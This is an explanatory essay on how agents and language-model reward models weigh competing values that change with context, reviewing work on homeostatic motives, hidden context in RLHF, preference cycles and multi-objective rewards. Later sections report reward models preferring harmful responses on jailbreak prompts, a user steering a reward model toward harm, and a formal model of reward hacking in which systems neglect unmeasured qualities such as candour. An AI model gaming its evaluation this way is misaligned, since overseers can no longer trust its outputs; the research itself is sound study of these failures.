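How an agent compares such motives is a harder question for Sloman's proposal. Suppose hunger triggers the goal of reaching the berry bushes while thirst triggers the goal of reaching the stream. The agent could follow the stronger trigger. If it measures all triggers on one scale, that scale serves as a common currency, although it measures urgency rather than expected reward.

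The agent could instead use a separate rule for each pair of motives. Five motives form 10 pairs. If each need can be low, medium or high, and only the two needs in a pair affect its rule, each pair requires nine rulings, so 90 rulings cover all 243 contexts. That is far fewer than the agent would need if it learned every preference separately. But pairwise rulings can form a circle, as the majority votes did, and they do not determine what the agent should do when one place partly satisfies both motives. Sloman's account therefore shows that motives can arise without reward more clearly than it shows how an agent should choose between them.

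### When the context changes before the food arrives

A rule that works well for the present can still produce bad plans. Suppose an animal is hungry in the morning and must choose between X and Y, but won't receive its choice until evening, when it will be thirsty.

With the weights used earlier for hunger and thirst, X beats Y by 2.6 to 1.4 in the morning, and Y beats X by the same scores in the evening. If the animal uses its morning weights, it chooses X. By evening it prefers Y and would give up anything worth less than 1.2 to swap, though it could have had Y for nothing. The agents in the earlier money pumps had gaps in their preferences, but this animal can rank every pair of options at every moment. It is vulnerable because it ranks the options for the same delivery differently in the morning and the evening.

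For bodily needs, the animal should use the weights that will apply when the outcome arrives. A Markov reward does this automatically if the state includes hunger and thirst. The animal has to predict its needs, but not perfectly. If there is a 30% chance that it will still be hungry in the evening, X is worth 0.3 × 2.6 + 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.76 and Y is worth 2.24, so it should still choose Y.

An agent that multiplies all its predicted future rewards by its present weights makes the same mistake as the animal. BECON chooses actions this way, although Bui and Huynh define its objective using each step's own weights for that step's reward. The inner agent in the emotional-preference design also applies its present weights to future rewards, but the outer network can compensate. The outer network learns whichever weights lead to longer survival, so it could weight water in the morning as if the agent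 were already thirsty, if that secured water for the evening.

The weights that will apply when a reward is delivered are not always the right ones to plan with. Someone who asks an assistant in the morning not to order dessert that evening wants the morning's priorities to prevail, even though they expect to want dessert later. This differs from the case of an animal that will be thirsty in the evening, because thirst changes what is good for the animal, while the craving is what the person hoped to overrule. Knowing only that the weights will change is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so a rule that maps context to weights must also specify which moment's weights to use when planning.

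An agent can abandon its own plan even when no weights change. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent values future play much less than play today. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted total for play to its discounted total for work.

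| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today, intending to work from tomorrow on. The next day it faces the same four values and plays again, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem assumes that the rankings of plans, both by each objective and by the agent as a whole, satisfy the four conditions for expected utility and don't change merely because time passes. The agent must also be indifferent between two plans that are equally good by every objective, every objective must affect the agent's ranking, and objectives may discount the future at different rates. No Markov reward built from the separate objectives can satisfy all these requirements.

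The proof relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the agent's value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values. If two plans differ only from tomorrow onwards and are equally good for play, any difference in their value comes from work, so the agent must discount it at work's rate, 0.9. If they are instead equally good for work, the agent must use play's rate, 0.5. No single discount factor can meet both requirements unless the two objectives discount at the same rate.

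Harsanyi's theorem also requires the weights to be the same in every state, but priorities can still depend on context because the context can affect the values being added. In the modular example, the arbiter always gave food and water equal weight, and the agent's choices still changed with its needs because each module's reward depended on its own shortfall.

Pitis avoids the impossibility by adding one number per objective to the state. In the work-and-play example, tracking how much play now counts relative to work is enough. After one day that ratio falls to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so a day of play is worth 0.28 instead of 0.5. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.28 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.98, slightly less than the 3 for starting at once, so the agent keeps to its plan. With this information in the state, the reward is again a scalar that depends only on the latest step.

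The drawback is that the agent's first day has a lasting influence. After ten days, play counts for less than 0.3% of its original weight, while an identical agent that starts that morning would spend the day playing. If the objectives belonged to successive generations of people, the first generation's view of the future would bind all later generations. Pitis therefore also considers a rule called historical discounting, which is less consistent over time but treats later generations more fairly.

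## Reward models for language models when values conflict

A language-model assistant also needs priorities that change with context. It should prioritize being helpful when a user asks about algebra, but avoiding harm when a user asks how to make explosives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of responses instead of writing these priorities down. They fit a reward model that gives the preferred responses higher scores, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well.

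### A score that depends on the prompt

The usual reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a response *y* to a prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry model turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b*:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to maximise the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

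The reward is a scalar, but it depends on context because the prompt is an input. A refusal can score well after a request for explosives and badly after a request for help with algebra, just as the same meal can earn different rewards depending on whether an agent is hungry or thirsty. The network can also score responses to prompts that were not in its training data. It has difficulty when people's judgements depend on context that is not in the prompt.

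### Judgements pooled from hidden contexts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's preference comparisons but is missing from the data given to the reward model, such as who made the comparison, which instructions they followed, and passing errors of judgement. In their main example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The omission slightly helps most users but greatly harms the low-income minority.

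A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that here amounts to the average share of comparisons a response wins. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. The example below uses three responses and invented shares of students.

| Response | Rank for high-income students (60%) | Rank for low-income students (40%) | Average win rate |
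|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Explanation of the grant | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Bare link to the grant form | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The explanation gets the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of students would choose it over the essay tips, when only 40% do. If the company removes the bare link from the comparisons, the tips get a higher reward than the explanation, and the predicted split is 60 to 40 in their favor. The reward model's ranking of the explanation and the tips therefore depends on whether the comparisons include the link, which every student considers worse than the explanation.

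The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the high-income students claimed to prefer the bare link to the explanation, the explanation's win rate would fall to 40% and the tips would come first.

More data would not solve the problem. Suppose the explanation is worth 10 more than the tips to a low-income student and 1 less to a high-income student, which makes it worth 3.4 more on average. If it were worth only 0.1 more to a low-income student, every student would make the same choices, but the explanation would be worth 0.56 less on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utilities from such comparisons, because the comparisons do not record how much each person cares. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response.

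The researchers also tested a real conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences has one set of comparisons that people judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each set and on both together. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response.

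| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score in the last row comes from a model that outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of that distribution lowers the rank of those that one group of judges would like and the other would reject. This cut the model's rate of preferring harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%. The jailbreaks came from a separate study, so the improvement extended to prompts outside the preference data.

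The distributions can also show that some context is missing. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure does not show which context is missing. A cautious score is appropriate only when a bad response does more harm than a dull one.

### Cycles that no score can fit

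Pooled judgements can also form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers three responses, where the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response preferred two-thirds of the time must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. The three score differences around the cycle would then have to add up to 2.08, but such differences always add up to zero.

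A reward model scores a response using its representation, a list of features that the network extracts from the text. Suppose the three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses equal scores, so it predicts 50% for a comparison that the third wins two-thirds of the time. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but it must then fit all three comparisons in the cycle.

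Dong and colleagues split the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest that any predictor could achieve, into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation preserves but no set of scores can fit. In the example, the best reward model predicts 50% for every comparison whether it uses one feature or two. Its excess loss is 0.057 for each comparison of different responses, which is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

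They measured both parts on synthetic data and three real datasets: joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi), and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). As the representation gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though less clearly for MT-Bench.

With the same data and a perfect fit, a finer representation cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because a model that can tell two responses apart can still give them the same score. An increase at larger sizes therefore probably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. It is more certain that a finer representation cannot remove a cycle.

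Training the representation and the reward together does not reliably find the best balance either. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data, in which each round favoured responses that had scored well in the previous one. Dong and colleagues prove that this process can settle only when the reward gives every remaining response the same score.

Recording the missing context can remove the cycle. Three raters can produce these two-thirds majorities even if each ranks the responses consistently, just as the food, water and safety modules did. A scalar reward that takes the rater's identity as an input fits all three rankings, but it doesn't determine how to rank the responses for a user whose priorities are unknown.

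### Several scores and a weight for each prompt

One repair is to score several attributes separately and let the prompt determine their weights. An early example is ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). It predicts 19 attributes of a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network uses features of the prompt to assign each attribute a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the attribute scores.

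The network can therefore put most of the weight on helpfulness after an algebra prompt and on safety after a dangerous one, much as hunger and thirst changed the weights on food and water.

Scores on most of the 19 attributes rose with response length, so any set of weights would have favoured long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity.

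On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from. It improved most on difficult conversations (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and did slightly worse on ordinary conversations. These results do not separate the effect of the gating from that of the extra training data, and they include no test on an attribute outside the original 19. Byrnes's point about vector agents also applies to this design. It cannot represent anything that an ordinary reward model could not, but people can inspect the attributes and change the weights.

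Later work found that the usefulness of separate scores depends on their accuracy. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one network on both comparisons and attribute ratings. On prompts unlike the training data, the ratings reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without a matching gain in quality. But a baseline with weak attribute scores did worse than a single-score model at picking the best of several responses.

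Handling many attributes is also difficult. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most multi-objective methods are efficient for only two to four objectives, whereas one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values. They add that the datasets used for ArmoRM did not have compatible attributes.

A designer can also use one score per group of people instead of one per attribute. Vamplew and colleagues describe a rule that gives the most weight to whichever group fares worst. Another rule multiplies the groups' scores together, so doubling all of one group's scores doesn't change the ranking. The designer then doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between the groups' scores, but the ranking still depends on where each group's zero is set.

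Developers can let the prompt determine how to mix several specialised language models, instead of weighting scores. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) includes a proof that a prompt-dependent mixture can reach combinations of rewards that no fixed mixture can. A network still has to learn which mixture suits a new prompt, and the proof does not show that it will.

### Stating the criterion

A person can also tell the reward model what matters. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) add a written context to the prompt, either a criterion or a short scenario. They show that the error in a predicted preference is at most the model's error when it has the right context plus the change in its prediction when it has the wrong one. For example, if the predicted difference between two responses is off by 0.2 in the right context, and the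 wrong context shifts it by a further 1.5, the total error is at most 1.7.

To test the first part, they used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion the better essay covers nutrition and history, and under the other it covers the effect on the food industry. Without a criterion, neither response is better. The table shows how often each model chose correctly on prompts that were not in the training set, and on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset by other researchers.

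| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Same model, fine-tuned to use context | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The fine-tuned model therefore handled new prompts with new criteria, and some of its advantage carried over to the second dataset. But it did poorly on criteria unlike those in its training. The experimenters asked it to prefer low-quality responses, which should have reversed its usual choices. In 51.8% of real conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, it still chose the response people had preferred. The ordinary reward model did so in 64.8% of them, and GPT-4 Turbo in 39.3%.

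Finding the right context is a separate problem. On the same Chatbot Arena conversations, a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and responses raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. A context that GPT-4 wrote after seeing which response the person preferred raised accuracy to 90.9%. That context could reveal the preferred response, so the gap overstates what better guessing could achieve.

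A single description of a user can be reused across many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. Their model matched 52.8% of these choices with no profile and 80.3% with the true profile. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from example choices, their model matched 63.7% with two examples and 76.2% with 32. Reusing a profile takes far less work than learning each preference separately, though real people may be less consistent than simulated ones.

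*MiCRo* (2025) needs fewer labelled contexts. It first learns several scoring functions from ordinary comparisons, then trains a router to weight them using 50 labelled examples for each attribute. On the preference reversals from Pitis and colleagues, it averaged 82% accuracy across nine attributes, ranging from 63% to 92%. Since the router was trained on examples of each attribute, this result does not show that it could handle a new one.

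### Showing a few example judgements

Some priorities are easier to show with examples than to describe. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model that takes a set of example comparisons as part of its input. For each response, it outputs a utility and a measure of confidence. The difference between two responses' utilities gives the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and the confidence determines how narrow the model's distribution around that probability is.

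A penalty in training keeps this distribution close to a uniform one, in which every probability is equally likely. If the penalty has weight λ, the lowest loss on a single comparison occurs at a probability of

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

With λ at 0.1, this probability is 11/12, or about 92%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparison would keep pushing it towards 100%. In the main version, Hong and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of examples, which allows more confident predictions when there is more evidence.

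Experimenters tested the reward model on standards that differed from its training data. With ordinary preferences about safety and helpfulness, more examples generally raised its accuracy. When the examples instead favoured harmful or dishonest responses, it followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. On moral dilemmas, the experimenters reversed anywhere from none to all of the examples, then compared that share with the share of new cases in which the model made the reversed choice. The two shares differed by an average of 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 points with 64.

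Another test mixed examples that favoured answering harmless requests with examples that favoured refusing dangerous ones. Changing the mixture moved the model smoothly between the two priorities. This ability depends partly on the penalty, since without it the model followed such mixtures less accurately and offered poorer trade-offs.

This is better evidence of generalisation than most other reward models provide, because the parameters stayed fixed while the standard changed. But reversing a familiar preference is a weaker test than resolving a conflict between values that the training data never set against each other, because the model has to learn little more than which direction the preference runs. For ordinary judgements, the method also needs examples to match a standard model that uses none. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy was 60.5% with one example and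 70.8% with 64, while a standard Bradley-Terry model reached 70.2% without any. A malicious user could also exploit the method's flexibility by supplying examples that favour harm.

### Balancing the items in a rubric

Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A language model acting as judge scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted combination of the scores. If the weights are fixed, training can keep improving qualities that are already good. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for first-person role play, where fixed weights favoured a fluent, detailed response that ignored this instruction.

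Their method gives more weight to criteria that the model does not yet meet. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses. The method estimates how fully the better responses satisfy each criterion, as a number P between 0 and 1, and multiplies the criterion's original weight by (1 − P)². It then rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

Suppose fluency and first-person role play start with weights of 0.5 each, and P is 0.9 for fluency and 0.4 for role play. The new weights are about 0.03 and 0.97. Under the original weights, a response that scores 10 for fluency and 3 for role play beats one that scores 8 and 4, by 6.5 to 6. Under the new weights, it loses 3.2 to 4.1.

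Huang and colleagues compared this with three other rules: a veto, which lets a failure on a strict requirement override everything else; the minimum rule, which concentrates on the lowest-scoring criterion; and fixed weights. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of writing, conversation, emotional understanding, science and health. The last two rows show the better of two versions.

| Rule | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion |
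|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed weights | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The minimum rule did worse than fixed weights here, although it can choose compromises that a weighted sum never does. Focal Reward improved most over fixed weights on the criteria that were hardest for the original model. In the general tasks, the smallest model met 47.4% of these criteria after training with Focal Reward and 39.2% with fixed weights, while its results on easy criteria barely changed. The improvement depended on updating the weights during training. When the researchers calculated them once and froze them, the smallest model averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, about the same as with fixed weights.

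Like the homeostatic reward, this rule raises a priority when there is a shortfall. But the shortfall is in the model's skill, not in anything the user needs, so a trivial criterion can gain weight because it is hard to satisfy. The benchmarks contain new prompts but do not test how the model ranks two criteria that cannot both be met.

### What models do when objectives compete

Even a reward with the right weights may not produce the intended priorities. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Training often maximised the easier objective at the expense of the harder one, even when their weights were equal. Reducing the weight on length to as little as a quarter did not reliably put correctness first. The paper therefore tries making the length reward depend on the correctness reward, which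 is closer to a priority rule than to a weighted sum.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem with three kinds of quality in formal descriptions of processes. Changing the reward's weights on these qualities failed to steer a Llama model and only partly steered a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In one comparison, extra weight on pragmatic quality raised it by 0.023 but lowered syntactic quality by 0.079. These are failures of learning, since the reward expressed the intended priority.

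Separate output layers can make the trade-off easier to control. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains one layer for each objective on a shared network and lets the user weight the objectives after training. When helpfulness and honesty conflicted, the helpfulness layer produced the most helpful responses and the honesty layer the most honest ones. Weighting them equally gave a compromise at least comparable to those from combining the rewards or averaging separately trained networks.

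Tests of deployed models show that developers' methods settle such conflicts differently. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues stress-tested model specifications, the documents that set out how AI companies want their models to behave. They generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles and gave them to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement often pointed to a contradiction or ambiguity in the specification. The results show that the models had different priorities, but not which model was right where the specification gives no clear answer.

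Long tasks can reveal a different failure. In BioBlue, a set of tests by Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, language models must keep quantities near a target, harvest a resource without exhausting it, or balance several objectives over many steps. Models often began well, then started maximising one quantity without limit, regardless of the target or the other objectives. They seldom recovered, though some runs succeeded to the end. The early success suggests that the models could represent the balance but did not maintain it. Both sets of tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so failure rates may be very different for the much more capable models of late 2026.

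### Could a capable model learn the trade-offs itself?

A model trained on a scalar reward might still learn internally when each value should take priority. ArmoRM provides some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues froze a network that had been an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, then trained one linear layer to read the 19 attributes from its internal features and a small network to weight them. The frozen features therefore already held much of the information needed to separate the attributes, though some of it may have come from the network's earlier training on text rather than from the scalar reward.

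Tests of an ordinary reward model by Pitis and colleagues support the same conclusion. Its accuracy rose from chance to 86.7% when it was given the criterion, although it had not been trained on the preference reversals. But it often ignored more unusual criteria, so it did not always use the relevant knowledge it had.

*reward-lens* (2026) examines two reward models to find the layer where a preference between two responses forms. In the single-score model, the difference in score reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whichever quality distinguished the responses. In the other model, ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, and the location varied much more between pairs of responses. The two kinds of training therefore seem to produce different internal processing, but the measurement does not show which handles conflicts better.

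A more capable model cannot recover information that is missing from the data. In the student example, two populations with very different needs make the same choices, so no learner could tell them apart from comparisons alone. A capable model might infer from its general knowledge that the grant matters more to poor students. That could give the right answer, but the knowledge would come from outside the reward.

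The jailbreak experiment differs because the harmful request appears in the prompt. A reward model could in principle have learned to favour safety after such requests and helpfulness after others. The model trained on both datasets still preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the tests. That model was small by current standards, and a more capable one might recognise more of the disguised requests.

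Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a system that divides limited effort among several qualities, some of which the evaluation misses altogether. The system has internalised the designer's true aims to some degree, and a number λ describes how far the evaluation drives its behaviour instead. If a quality has true weight *w* and the evaluation gives it weight *r*, the system acts on a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation misses the quality, *r* is zero and the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

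Suppose accuracy and candour each have a true weight of 0.5, but the evaluation measures only accuracy, with a weight of 0.5, and λ is 0.5. The system then acts on a weight of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for candour. If quality grows with the square root of effort, it puts 80% of its effort into accuracy and 20% into candour, instead of splitting it equally. Wang and Huang prove that some such distortion remains whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation misses at least one quality.

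If the model had fully internalised its designer's aims, λ would be zero and the distortion would disappear. The theorem assumes that the model has not fully internalised them, so it cannot show that training on a scalar reward could never make it do so. The theorem applies equally to vector rewards.

The same work argues that the gap grows as systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate evaluation. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 20 tools create at least 210. Evaluations that grow only in proportion to the number of tools would cover a shrinking share of these qualities. A general rule learned from the measured cases might extend to the others, but developers would have to test it on combinations held out of training.
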